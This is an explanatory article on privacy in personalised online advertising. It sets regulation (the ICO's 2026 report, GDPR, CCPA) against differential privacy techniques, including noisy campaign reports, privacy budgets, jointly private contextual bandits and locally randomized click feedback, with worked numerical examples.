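The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considered newer advertising systems in a report of 13 November 2026. The ICO warns that these systems may combine what people type to a chatbot with their behaviour and other signals, and infer things people would not reasonably expect. Its main finding is that language models and AI agents create no new data protection requirements for online advertising, though they may change how companies have to apply the existing ones.

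A company remains responsible when an AI agent runs its campaign. It has to understand what information enters the system and which inferences affect the choice of ads, including any about special category data. The ICO also wants companies to get evidence about their suppliers' data and controls, instead of relying on labels or contractual promises.

This is hard for a company whose model has learned traits that are not labeled. Searching the database for a column called "religion" would find nothing, so the company would need to run an audit like those on Likes, testing whether its embeddings or choice of ads can predict the trait. The report applies existing law and is not a ruling against any company, but the ICO plans to use its findings in a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

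Randomizing clicks would also leave exposed any trait that a language model can infer from the conversations alone.

### A different rule in California

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets a company use sensitive data until the person tells it to limit that use, while the GDPR generally requires explicit consent first. The California right to limit also does not apply when a company collects or processes sensitive data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person, but under the EU court's interpretation, the GDPR's requirement applies regardless of purpose.

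In the running example, a platform that only wanted more clicks could therefore argue in California that this right does not apply, even though its algorithm sorts people by the trait. But the Act treats inferences that a company uses to build a profile as personal information, so people can ask to see them.

### What law and noise can each do

Law can cover information that differential privacy adds no noise to. In the Xandr case, the sensitive fact was in the data sent with the ad request, before any click, so randomizing clicks would not have helped. Law can also restrict what companies do with knowledge that differential privacy lets them have. An advertiser may learn from differentially private statistics that members of a group click an ad more often, and a law can still forbid the advertiser from targeting them.

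Data protection law can still apply to a platform that collects only noisy clicks. Suppose the platform in the example labelled everyone whose device reported a click as a member of the group. At ε = 1, only 5.8% of those labels would be correct, but they could still be special category data, because under C-252/21 incorrect information counts too.

Noise protects users even from people who ignore the law and from officials whom the law entitles to the data. It covers age and income as well as the traits in Article 9, and it limits what can be inferred from weak clues without anyone having to decide whether they "reveal" something. It also takes effect before the data leave the device, while the Norwegian decision came more than six years after the conduct it punished. A new owner of the platform could release an update that stops randomizing future clicks, but could not recover the true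 clicks behind reports already sent.

Legal protections are a poor substitute for added noise when exposure would do serious or irreversible harm. If an inferred orientation or religion could put someone in danger, the designer should choose local differential privacy and accept less accurate ads. Global differential privacy is reasonable when an audit finds that the clicks reveal little, the platform deletes them quickly, and outsiders can verify the deletion. Clicks on a seemingly neutral ad for a nursing degree could identify gay men, so the designer can't judge the risk by the ads' subject alone. Designs that use trusted hardware or an intermediary to mix people's reports may suit intermediate cases.

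## Protecting the outputs: global privacy in reports and ad selection

Under global differential privacy, a platform keeps the raw clicks and has to protect everything computed from them that leaves its servers, mainly the reports advertisers receive and the ads people see.

### A procedure for reports

Korolova had shown that exact campaign figures could reveal one person's age or sexual orientation. In response to her attacks, Yehuda Lindell and Eran Omri proposed in *A Practical Application of Differential Privacy to Personalized Online Advertising* (2011) that Facebook keep its targeting tools but add noise to campaign statistics before advertisers saw them. A platform can do this in five steps.

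First, it lists every release, meaning every number computed from people's data that reaches an outsider. Releases include impressions, clicks and breakdowns by age or gender. Conversion counts also qualify because they combine the platform's records with the advertiser's, as *Click Without Compromise* (2024) describes. So do reach figures, which in Li's model of an attacker can help an advertiser choose its next campaign. The invoice is also a release, though it is easy to forget. An advertiser who pays 50 cents per click and is billed $156 knows that the ad received exactly 312 clicks, even if the report was noisy.

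Second, it caps what each person can contribute. Someone who clicks an ad 40 times raises the total by 40, and noise that hides one click would not hide that person. If the platform counts at most *c* clicks per person, replacing one person's data changes the total by at most *c*. This maximum change is called the total's sensitivity. Breakdowns raise the sensitivity. Suppose a report counts one click per person but splits the clicks separately by age, gender, region and hour. Replacing one person can lower one figure by 1 and raise another by 1 in each of the four splits, so the sensitivity is 8.

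Third, the platform sets a total ε, or budget, for all reports that use a person's data, and gives each report a share of it.

Fourth, it adds a random number to each figure from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. For a report with sensitivity *c* and share ε, the density of the noise *x* is

(ε / 2c) · e^(−ε|x|/c).

Replacing one person's data changes the true figures by at most *c* in total, so the probability of any particular report changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, each figure in the report with four splits is within 24 of the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 3 for a plain total. The platform can round the results and set negative counts to zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, because these steps are post-processing.

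Fifth, it stops using a person's data in new reports when their budget runs out. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes a LinkedIn system that adds noise to ad analytics and aims to stop anyone from inferring one member's click from the results. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) adds a service to manage the budget, because unlimited repeats of a query would make the noise useless.

Refusing a report can itself leak information. If the platform refuses a report because one person in a small audience has no privacy budget left, the advertiser learns that this person was active. A safer approach is to deduct the same amount from everyone's budget for each report, whether or not they appear in it, so that refusals depend only on how many reports the platform has issued. The platform could instead silently drop people whose budgets have run out, which wastes less budget but makes later reports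 undercount.

### Ten reports about one person

Suppose an advertiser has narrowed an audience until only one person could match, and thinks it 50% likely that she does. The true count is 1 if she matches and 0 if she doesn't. The platform counts her at most once and adds noise at ε = 0.5. Any noisy count of 1 or more multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the advertiser's certainty rises to

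e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 62%.

No result can raise it further, and a noisy count of 20 is no more convincing than a noisy count of 1.

Ten campaigns aimed at the same person produce ten reports, each with fresh noise. By composition, the reports can multiply the odds by up to e^5, or about 148, which gives a certainty of 99.3%. The advertiser reaches this limit only if all ten noisy counts are at least 1, which happens about once in 1,000 tries even if the person matches. On average, each report multiplies the odds by about 1.11 if the person matches, which is the figure used in the last column of the table.

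| Reports at ε = 0.5 each | Highest possible certainty | Typical certainty if she matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 53% |
| 5 | 92% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 74% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 89% |
| 40 | over 99.999% | 99% |

The budget must therefore cover all campaigns together, including those of other advertisers, since a company can open several accounts or share results with another company. If the ten reports share a total ε of 0.5, each gets 0.05 and the certainty cannot exceed 62%. But each count is then accurate only to within about 60, compared with about 6 for a single report at ε = 0.5. An error of 60 is tolerable for an ad with 3,000 clicks but makes the count useless for an ad with 40.

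The platform can use less of its privacy budget by reporting only new clicks each time. Suppose a campaign lasts ten weeks and the platform counts one click per person over the whole campaign. If each weekly report covers only that week, replacing one person's data changes at most two of the ten figures. Adding noise scaled to a sensitivity of 2 then protects all ten reports at a total ε of 0.5, and each is accurate to within about 12 clicks. If the platform reported the running total each week, a click in the first week would appear in all ten reports, and the error would go back up to 60.

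These limits hold even when an ad targets a single person. To find a friend's age, Korolova ran five ads, one for each possible age. If the friend were a different age, two of the five counts would change. If each report had noise at ε = 0.5, an advertiser who thought all five ages equally likely could raise its estimate for one of them from 20% to at most 40%.

### Noise and the bill

Noise in ad counts is a problem when payments depend on them. In *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations*, Laro, Chen and colleagues (2023), who work at Apple, object that a platform must know how many times it showed an ad to charge for it, and that the law does not permit noise in such payments. The legal point may depend on the country and the contract, but few advertisers would welcome noise in their bills. They propose an algorithm for personalised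 recommendations that allows measurement to be both precise and differentially private.

One general way to get both privacy and exact billing is to randomize the choice of ad. If each person's data change the probability of their seeing a particular ad by at most a factor of e^ε, the choices are private. Counting the showings exactly is then post-processing, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee, so the advertiser can pay an exact amount per showing. This does not work for payment per click, because the person's click is not randomized.

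### A bandit with noisy totals

Adding noise to reports does not protect the choice of ads. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2022) point out in *Dynamic Global Sensitivity for Differentially Private Contextual Bandits* that a system's recommendations can reveal a person's preferences even if the clicks stay secret.

A bandit without context keeps a running total of clicks for each ad. If it chooses ads from noisy totals, its choices are post-processing of those totals and therefore private. But it uses the totals in every round. If it added fresh noise to the true totals each time, a click in the first of 10,000 rounds would affect nearly 10,000 noisy totals, and each of them would use up some of the privacy budget.

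An early remedy, the tree-based mechanism, adds noise to sums over blocks of one round, two rounds, four rounds and so on, and builds each running total from a few of these noisy sums. In 10,000 rounds, each click enters only about 15 sums. Later algorithms added even less noise by working in phases. At the end of each phase, they computed one noisy total from that phase's clicks and discarded all clicks from earlier phases, so each click entered only one total. When phases double in length, this discards about half the data. In 2021, Hu and co-workers conjectured that an optimal private algorithm has to discard data in this way.

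Azize, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy*, refuted the conjecture with two algorithms, DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED. In advertising terms, both work as follows:

1. Show every ad a fixed number of times, add up its clicks, and add Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε to each total.
2. Score each ad from its noisy click rate and its number of showings, and pick the ad with the best score.
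3. Show that ad for a whole batch without changing any total.
4. Add up the batch's clicks, add fresh noise of the same size, and add the result to the ad's old noisy total.
5. Go back to step 2. An ad's next batch is always larger than its last by a fixed factor, such as 2.

Step 4 makes forgetting unnecessary. Each click enters the sum for only one batch, and one draw of noise protects that sum. The old total is already private, so adding it to the new sum is post-processing.

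An algorithm that keeps a running total across batches also accumulates the noise from every batch, but there are few batches. Suppose it has shown an ad with a 3% click rate 131,071 times, in 17 batches that doubled in size from 1 to 65,536. At ε = 1, the 17 draws of noise typically move the total by about 6 clicks, while ordinary chance moves it by about 62. An algorithm that used only the latest batch would have one draw of noise but only 65,536 showings, so its typical error in the click rate would be 0.067 percentage points instead of 0.047.

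The scores in step 2 treat noise and chance together. Suppose an ad's noisy click rate is *x*, and the algorithm asks whether its true rate could be *y*. The relevant distance is

d_ε(x, y) = min over z between x and y of [ ε·|z − x| + kl(z, y) ],

where kl(z, y) = z ln(z/y) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − y)). The rate that people's clicks actually produced is *z*. The kl term measures how unlikely it is that chance moved the rate from *y* to *z*, and the other term how unlikely it is that noise moved it from *z* to *x*.

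Suppose an ad has been shown *n* times by round *t* and has a noisy click rate of *x*. DP-KLUCB scores the ad by the highest click rate it could still plausibly have, which is the largest *y* for which n · d_ε(x, y) is at most ln t. DP-IMED calculates n · d_ε(x, x*) + ln n for each ad, where x* is the highest noisy rate of any ad, and picks the ad with the lowest result. It can pick an ad with a low noisy rate only while that ad has been shown few times.

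### What private selection costs

Azize and colleagues also prove how much any such private algorithm must lose. Over *T* rounds, for large *T*, regret is at least about

ln T · Σₐ Δₐ / d_ε(μₐ, μ*),

where μₐ is the true click rate of a weaker ad *a*, μ* is that of the best ad, and Δₐ is the gap between them. The regret of DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED is at most this amount times the growth factor of the batches, which can be as close to 1 as the designer likes.

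Above a certain ε, the minimum loss is the same as without privacy. For two ads with click rates of 3% and 2%, this threshold is about ε = 0.42. Over a million showings, the formula gives a loss of about 71 clicks at ε = 1, the same as without noise, and about 161 at ε = 0.1. Actual losses in a short campaign can be much larger, because the formula leaves out terms that matter early on.

In simulations of a million rounds with five arms, both algorithms had lower regret than three earlier private ones in every setting tested, by up to a factor of ten on average. The arms in the two main tests gave a reward between 25% and 75% of the time. Ads are clicked far less often, so the same noise would distort their totals more, and the simulations don't measure how large the advantage would be in advertising.

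The guarantee covers one click from a person who appears in one round, so a platform still has to cap how many rounds per person it learns from. A learner under local privacy has higher regret than this one because the platform never sees the true clicks.

### Why personalised ads need another definition

A bandit without context chooses the next ad without regard to who will see it, so the ad reveals nothing new about that person. A personalised ad is useful only if it depends on the person, and plain differential privacy limits that dependence. A platform can still randomize an answer about one person, but the answer then loses much of its usefulness. Mandal, Mitchell and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy for Targeted Advertising*, overstate this problem when they call differential privacy "inherently inapplicable to queries about particular individuals", and they propose a different definition.

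Suppose half of a site's visitors are cyclists and half are gardeners. Each group clicks its own ad 5% of the time and the other group's ad 1% of the time. Under plain differential privacy at ε = 1, the platform can be at most 2.72 times as likely to show the cycling ad to a cyclist as to a gardener. If it is equally accurate for both groups, it can show people the right ad at most 73% of the time. Even at that limit, it loses about 108 clicks in 10,000 showings and 10,800 in a million compared with always showing the right ad, however well it has learned the two groups' tastes. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proves that, in general, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds when both contexts and clicks are private and the guarantee covers every ad.

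One option is to protect only the clicks and treat the context as public, as Wang and colleagues do. Their algorithm adds less noise over time because each click changes the model less as training progresses. But in advertising, the context includes browsing history and past clicks, which can reveal more than the latest click.

The usual solution is joint differential privacy, which covers everyone's ads except the person's own. Let S and S′ be two histories that differ only in the context and click of the person in round *t*. As Azize and Basu (2024), in *What is the Complexity of Joint Differential Privacy in Linear Contextual Bandits?*, state the definition, for every round *t* and every set E of possible later ads,

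Pr[(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T) ∈ E | S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T) ∈ E | S′] + δ.

The ads before round *t* need no protection, because the platform chose them before it had this person's data. The guarantee does not cover the ad in round *t* itself. It covers all later ads, even if an attacker controls every later visitor and chooses what they click. An advertiser with thousands of fake accounts could therefore pool all the ads those accounts receive and still learn little about a real person who came before them.

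### Private linear bandits since 2018

Shariff and Sheffet built their algorithm on LinUCB, a standard contextual bandit. It describes each pairing of a person and an ad by a list *x* of *d* numbers, called features, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. To estimate the weights, LinUCB keeps two running totals over past rounds:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ and u = Σ r x,

where *r* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. V records which combinations of features the platform has already tried, and *u* records which ones earned clicks. The estimated weights are V⁻¹u. LinUCB picks the ad with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.

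The private version uses the tree-based mechanism to add noise to both totals, and enlarges the bonus to account for that noise. The platform uses the current person's exact features only to pick that person's ad. The ads other people see depend on that person only through the noisy totals.

The loss due to privacy in this algorithm grows with the square root of *T*, as fast as the loss due to learning. In the best known lower bound, the loss due to privacy does not grow with *T*. Azize and Basu posed this gap as an open problem in 2024.

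A year later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) partly closed this gap in *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*. They assume that visitors arrive at random from a fixed population, whereas the 2018 result allows any sequence of visitors. Ordinary private regression does badly on combinations of features that rarely occur, so their algorithm first learns, privately, how to reweight the features and then fits the model with those weights. The performance lost to privacy no longer grows with time, so they call joint privacy almost free.

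The general 2025 bound rises steeply with the number of features. With 100 features, it improves on the 2018 bound only if ε is below about 0.00001, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second bound, for a platform choosing among a small number of ads, is much better.

Clicks are yes-or-no events, and a weighted sum can predict a probability below 0 or above 1. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, extends joint privacy to models that avoid this, such as logistic regression, again for any sequence of visitors. These models have no formula like V⁻¹u, so the platform has to add noise to the fitting procedure itself. Sarmasarkar also points out that if the algorithm updates its model whenever an unusual visitor arrives, the timing of the update reveals information about that visitor, so the privacy proof has to cover it. The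 performance lost to privacy still grows with the square root of *T*.

*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design that works with many kinds of model. The platform collects a batch of data, fits one model to it with a private method, discards the batch, and uses the model to choose ads during the next batch, which is twice as long. The model acts as a public billboard that anyone may see, and each person's ad depends only on the model and that person's own context. Forgetting matters here too, because the privacy loss would add up if the platform used a batch in more than one fit.

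The table leaves out constants and logarithms. *A* is the number of ads and *F* the number of candidate models.

| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Shariff and Sheffet | d√T + d^(3/4)·√(T/ε) | Any sequence |
| Chen, Li and colleagues, general | d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε | Random |
| Chen, Li and colleagues, few ads | √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε | Random |
| Sarmasarkar | d√T + d√(T/ε) | Any sequence |
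| Attias and colleagues | √(A·T·ln F) · (1 + 1/√ε) | Random |

Attias and colleagues tested their design on 100 public classification datasets rather than on live advertising, treating each label as an action and running 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. On two of the three datasets they discuss in detail, their best version at ε = 1 performed nearly as well as a learner that saw the correct answer every time. They tuned each algorithm separately for each dataset and privacy level. A platform that tuned on its users' data would have to count that tuning toward its privacy budget. Their δ of 0.00001 is as large as 1/*n* in the longest runs, so a platform with that many people should choose a smaller δ.

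### What a person's own ad still reveals

Joint differential privacy does not limit what an onlooker can infer about a person from that person's own ad. As Chen, Li and colleagues note, the ad must contain information about the context, or personalisation would achieve nothing. In the example of 10,000 people, each person's context in the second round includes whether they clicked earlier. A jointly private platform can therefore show the first ad again to exactly the 312 people who clicked it, which leaves the onlooker's estimate at 38%.

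An advertiser can draw the same conclusion about a visitor it recognises on its own website. If the platform publishes its model, as the billboard design allows, an outsider can also look up which contexts lead to the ad. Adding noise to the model barely affects this inference, because the noise preserves the general pattern that links traits to ads.

To limit the inference, the platform also has to randomize which ad each person sees, but in this example that works worse than showing everyone the same ad. Showing the first ad again to the 312 people and the second ad to everyone else gets about 524 clicks. If each person instead gets their intended ad with probability 73% and the other ad otherwise, which satisfies ε = 1, the onlooker's estimate falls to 5.8%, but the platform gets only about 461 clicks. Showing everyone the second ad would get 500 clicks and reveal nothing about anyone.

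The randomized choice performs so poorly because few people clicked the first ad. Even with the best probabilities, personalising the second round beats showing everyone the second ad only when ε is above about 2.2. At that value, seeing the first ad on someone's screen raises the onlooker's estimate from 4% to about 11%. A platform that wants stronger protection should not use the earlier click to choose the ad.

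## Protecting the inputs: learning from randomized clicks

A platform that adds noise only to its reports and ad choices still has every true click on its servers. Under local differential privacy, the platform receives only randomized clicks, and has to use this often false data to work out which ads do well.

### How often the device tells the truth

In Warner's survey method, the designer chooses how often people answer truthfully. For clicks, the designer could choose two such probabilities, because the device might treat clicks and non-clicks differently. Let p₁₁ be the probability that the device reports a click when the person clicked, and p₀₀ the probability that it reports no click when the person did not. Gajane and colleagues give the condition for ε-local privacy:

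p₁₁ / (1 − p₀₀) ≤ e^ε and p₀₀ / (1 − p₁₁) ≤ e^ε.

The first ratio divides how often people who clicked report "click" by how often people who didn't click do. The second divides how often people who didn't click report "no click" by how often people who clicked do.

The randomization must drop some true clicks, even though clicks are rare, and add some false ones. If it reported every true click, p₁₁ would be 1 and the second ratio would be infinite, because a report of "no click" would prove that the person had not clicked. The false clicks are needed because every reported click would otherwise be real.

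The reports are most useful when p₀₀ + p₁₁ is as large as possible. Multiplying out the two conditions and adding them gives

p₀₀ + p₁₁ ≤ 2e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The device reaches this limit by telling the truth with the same probability in both cases:

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This is 62% at ε = 0.5, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4.

### Recovering the click rate

If the true click rate is μ, people who clicked contribute pμ to the share of "click" reports, and people who didn't contribute (1 − p)(1 − μ). The expected share is therefore

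λ = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)μ.

The platform measures the share, λ̂, and solves for the click rate:

μ̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

At ε = 1, this means subtracting 0.269 and dividing by 0.462. In the example, about 28.34% of devices report a click. The formula turns this into 3.12%, which is the true rate of 312 clicks per 10,000 people. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

The platform can get the same result by counting each "click" report as 1.58 clicks and each "no click" report as −0.58, then averaging. If 500 people see an ad with a click rate of 3%, the average has about a one in four chance of being negative. The platform can show the advertiser zero instead, but it should keep negative values in its own calculations, because rounding them up to zero before averaging several estimates would overstate the click rate.

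### The corrupt bandit problem

A platform that learns while it shows ads also has to decide which ad to show next. Gajane and colleagues call this a corrupt bandit problem, because the feedback is a corrupted version of the reward. Each ad *a* has a true click rate μₐ, which the platform never observes, and a rate λₐ at which devices report clicks. A corruption function gₐ links the two:

gₐ(μₐ) = λₐ.

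The platform knows this function but neither rate. For randomized response, gₐ is the straight line that gives λ from μ. The functions may differ between ads, for example if devices add more noise to clicks on health ads. Regret still counts true clicks, so the algorithm has to maximise true clicks using only the randomized ones.

Gajane and colleagues first prove how much any algorithm must lose. Suppose the best ad has a click rate of μ\*. To rule out that a weaker ad *a* is just as good, the platform has to notice that devices report clicks on it at the rate λₐ and not at the rate gₐ(μ\*). Each showing of the ad supplies evidence of kl(λₐ, gₐ(μ\*)) on average, where kl is the same measure of distance between two rates that DP-KLUCB uses. An algorithm that performs well on every problem has to collect about ln T of this evidence over *T* rounds. For large *T*, its regret is therefore at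 least about

ln T · Σₐ Δₐ / kl(λₐ, gₐ(μ\*)).

The bound shows why the corruption function should be strictly monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls as the click rate rises. Suppose each device reported only whether its owner responded in the same way to two showings of an ad. Ads with click rates of 30% and 70% would both produce the report "same" 58% of the time. The distance in the bound would be zero, so no amount of data would reveal which ad was better. A falling function avoids this problem, because a device that reports the opposite of the true response 73.1% of the time is exactly as informative as one that reports the true response 73.1% of the time, provided the platform knows which it is.

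### Two algorithms

The first algorithm, kl-UCB-CF, gives each ad the benefit of the doubt:

1. Show every ad once.
2. For each ad, calculate λ̂ₐ, the share of its Nₐ reports that say "click".
3. Find the highest true click rate *q* that is still plausible, which is the largest *q* for which Nₐ · kl(λ̂ₐ, gₐ(q)) is at most ln t + 3 ln ln t.
4. Show the ad with the highest such *q*, add the new report to its record, and return to step 2.

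The second, TS-CF, adapts Thompson sampling:

1. Start two counters at zero for each ad, one for "click" reports and one for "no click" reports.
2. For each ad, draw a random reporting rate θₐ from the range that its counters make plausible. Formally, this is a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the counters plus one.
3. Convert each draw into a click rate with the inverse function gₐ⁻¹, and show the ad with the highest result.
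4. Add 1 to the counter that matches the device's report, and return to step 2.

For large *T*, the regret of both algorithms matches the lower bound, so no other algorithm can do substantially better from the same reports. With randomized response, Gajane and colleagues simplify the guarantee to

Regret(T) ≤ ((e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1))² · Σₐ (2 ln T / Δₐ) + O(√ln T),

where the last term grows more slowly than ln T. The squared factor comes from the slope of the corruption function, 2p − 1, which shrinks the visible gap between two ads. The amount of data needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square. At ε = 1 the factor is about 4.7, though the actual penalty is larger for ads that people rarely click. The 2 in the formula is looser than it needs to be, since the inequality that the proof relies on gives ½.

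If every ad has the same ε, converting reports into click rates does not change which ad comes first, because the same increasing function applies to every score. Apart from ties, both algorithms then choose the same ads as their ordinary versions would if they treated the noisy reports as real clicks. But an auction also multiplies click rates by bids, so the conversion can change the winner. An ad with a 50-cent bid and a 3% click rate is worth 1.5 cents per showing, and one with a 40-cent bid and a 4% click rate is worth 1.6 cents. Without the conversion, the rates would be 28.3% and 28.7%, and the first ad would wrongly win with 14.1 cents to the second's 11.5.

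### A few rounds by hand

Suppose a platform runs TS-CF on two new ads, A and B, at ε = 1. The random draws below are made up. The algorithm gets the click rates in brackets by subtracting 0.269 from each draw and dividing by 0.462.

| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Ad shown | What the person did | Device's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 (18%) | 0.52 (54%) | B | Ignored it | Click |
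| 2 | 0.61 (74%) | 0.48 (46%) | A | Ignored it | No click |
| 3 | 0.22 (−11%) | 0.70 (93%) | B | Ignored it | No click |
| 4 | 0.41 (31%) | 0.33 (13%) | A | Clicked | Click |

After four rounds, each ad has one "click" report and one "no click" report. The click on A was real and the one on B was not, but the platform's records of the two ads are identical. This ambiguity protects the user as intended, but it also means the platform needs tens of thousands of showings to tell an ad with a 3% click rate from one with 2%.

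The other algorithm, kl-UCB-CF, is easier to follow later in a campaign. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds the platform has these records:

| | Showings | "Click" reports | Estimated click rate | Highest plausible click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1,697 | 3.0% | 10.3% |
| B | 4,000 | 1,113 | 2.0% | 10.9% |

The algorithm shows B next. B's estimate is lower, but it is based on fewer reports, so B could still be the better ad.

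### What the experiments tested

Gajane and colleagues simulated ten arms, one that gave a reward 90% of the time and nine that gave a reward 80% of the time. They ran up to 100,000 rounds and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

In the first experiment, devices reported the true outcome 60% of the time for the best arm and 90% of the time for the others, so the best arm produced positive feedback in only 58% of rounds, compared with 74% for the rest. Algorithms that treated this feedback as reward were bound to prefer the wrong arms, and the experiment included three of them to show this. A fairer comparison was with a simple wrapper, which corrects each report separately and passes the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm. kl-UCB-CF and TS-CF had lower regret than the wrapper, because the wrapper does not account for how much the correction increases the variation in the data. Their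 advantage grew with time.

In the second experiment, all arms had the same ε, which the researchers varied from 1/8 to 8. Regret fell as ε rose, but levelled off below 1/4 and above 4. Above 4, devices almost always report clicks accurately, so there is little noise left to remove. Gajane and colleagues say both plateaus occur because changes in ε at the extremes barely alter the level of privacy. At the low end, regret probably also levelled off because the algorithms had too little information at ε = 1/8 to do much better than choosing arms at random, which would lose 9,000 rewards in 100,000 rounds.

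The researchers also compared their algorithms at ε = 1 with DP-UCB-INT, a bandit algorithm with global differential privacy, and repeated all three experiments on four other sets of arms. None of the experiments used real ads or people, and the arms gave rewards so often that they were much easier to tell apart than ads with click rates of 2% and 3%.

The wrapper idea is also useful when the feedback is a number, such as the value of a purchase. In *Locally Differentially Private (Contextual) Bandits Learning*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020) have each device add bell-curve noise to the number it reports and pass the result to any existing bandit algorithm. They prove that this works for a wide range of problems. For clicks, randomized response is much more precise. At ε = 1, each corrected report has a standard deviation of about 1 click, compared with about 4.8 for bell-curve noise, even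 if the designer accepted a δ of 0.00001.

### Click rates that change

People tire of ads, and an ad for umbrellas does better in the rain. An algorithm that weighs all past reports equally may keep showing last month's best ad. Gajane (2023), in *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment*, adapts kl-UCB-CF to click rates that stay constant for a while and then change abruptly at unknown times. The new algorithm, SW-KLUCB-CF, follows the same steps but uses only the reports from the last *w* rounds. If the number of periods with constant rates is *L*, the recommended window is

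w = √(4eT / (L + 4)).

Apart from logarithmic factors, regret then grows with the square root of *T*, the best possible rate even without privacy. Algorithms designed for constant click rates can lose a fixed amount per round indefinitely.

The platform must know the number of changes in advance, and Gajane did not test the algorithm in experiments. The recommended window also looks too short for advertising. For a million rounds and four periods, it is about 1,170 rounds. If two ads shared those rounds equally at ε = 1, the typical error in each estimated click rate would be about 4 percentage points, which is more than most ads' click rates. A platform with rarely clicked ads would need a much longer window and would react more slowly to changes.

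### Which fields to randomize

The corrupt bandit method randomizes only the click. The platform chooses the ad, so it knows what each person saw, and if it personalizes ads, it also has the context. Randomizing the click may be enough protection when a site chooses ads without using any data about the person, but not when the context itself is sensitive, as it is for Grindr users.

To hide the context as well, the designer has to let the device choose the ad, because the platform can't use a context it doesn't have. But the choice then reveals part of the context. If devices pick a cycling ad for cyclists, a request for that ad reveals the owner's hobby to the platform. The designer should therefore also hide which ad the device chose. The device could download all the candidate ads in advance and display one without reporting which.

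| What the device randomizes | What the platform still sees | Who chooses the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Exact context and the ad shown | Platform |
| Click and context | The ad shown, which reveals part of the context | Device |
| Click, context and ad | Only that the device sent a report | Device |

One way to randomize all three is to treat each combination as a single answer. With ten groups of people, two ads and two possible responses, there are 40 combinations. At ε = 1, the device reports the true combination with probability e / (e + 39), or 6.5%, and each of the others with probability 2.4%. This protects the whole record at ε = 1, whereas randomizing the three fields separately at ε = 1 each could bring the total to 3.

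### Why every showing needs a report

Gajane and colleagues note that advertising systems usually send feedback only when someone clicks, because reporting every non-click would burden mobile networks. Randomized response cannot hide clicks in such a system, because any report reveals that the person clicked, even if its randomized value is "no click". To hide clicks, the device has to send a randomized report every time it shows an ad, at a time that does not depend on whether the person clicked.

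A device could save traffic by sending a message only when its randomized answer is "click". This gives the same privacy, but the platform would count lost messages as "no click" answers. For an ad with a 3% click rate at ε = 1, losing 2% of messages lowers the estimate to 1.8%. Gajane and colleagues leave lost feedback to future work. If devices also send a message for "no click", the platform can at least count the missing reports.

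The same problem arises with context. *Locally Private Nonparametric Contextual Multi-armed Bandits with Transfer Learning* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides people into groups with similar contexts and estimates each ad's reward in each group. If a device sent data only about its owner's group, the platform would learn which group that was. Every device therefore sends two noisy numbers for every combination of group and remaining ad. One indicates whether the person was in that group and saw that ad, and the other gives the reward if so. Before noise is added, both numbers are zero for every combination except the true one.

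The platform uses the totals to drop weak ads from each group and to split groups once its estimates are precise enough. When it splits a group, it has to discard the group's old reports, because it can't tell which half each person belonged to. Asking again would use more of each person's privacy budget.

### Personalised ads without visible contexts

Zheng and colleagues adapt LinUCB, the contextual bandit that Shariff and Sheffet made jointly private. In that version, the platform adds noise to its running totals of *x xᵀ* and *r x*, where *x* is the list of features and *r* records the click. In the local version, each device adds the noise instead:

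1. The platform sends its current estimates to the device.
2. The device uses its owner's exact features to pick the ad with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
3. It observes whether the person clicks.
4. It adds noise to its own *x xᵀ* and *r x*, and sends only the results.
5. The platform adds them to its totals and updates its estimates.

Because *x* depends on both the person and the ad, this noise protects the context, the ad and the click. With 100 features, the device must add noise to 5,150 numbers. The accumulated noise can also make the first total unusable for calculating the uncertainty bonus, so the platform adds a correction that grows over time.

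*Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026) explains that hiding the context makes learning harder because the platform cannot tell which context a noisy reward came from. Zheng and colleagues proved that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) and conjectured that this was close to the best possible.

Chen and Rakhlin (2025) disproved that conjecture in *Decision Making in Changing Environments* with an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T. In each round, the platform sends the device a randomizer and a rule that assigns an ad to every possible context. The device applies the rule to its exact context, observes the click, and passes the context, ad and click through the randomizer together.

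The simplest randomizer answers one yes-or-no question about the whole record, such as whether a cyclist saw the cycling ad and clicked it. At ε = 1, the device sends "yes" with probability 82% if the true answer is yes and 50% if it is no. Chen and Rakhlin show that a suitable random mix of such questions distinguishes between two possible populations as well as any other private report, up to a constant factor, as long as ε is not large. A device may therefore need to send only one noisy bit.

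These contextual methods don't hide the ad on the person's screen. Zheng and colleagues accept this because the choice of ad stays on the device. But if a device shows the first ad again only when its owner really clicked it, an onlooker can still reach the 38% estimate, just as under joint differential privacy. To prevent this, the device has to choose the ad based on its randomized answer.

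## Comparing the costs and the designs in between

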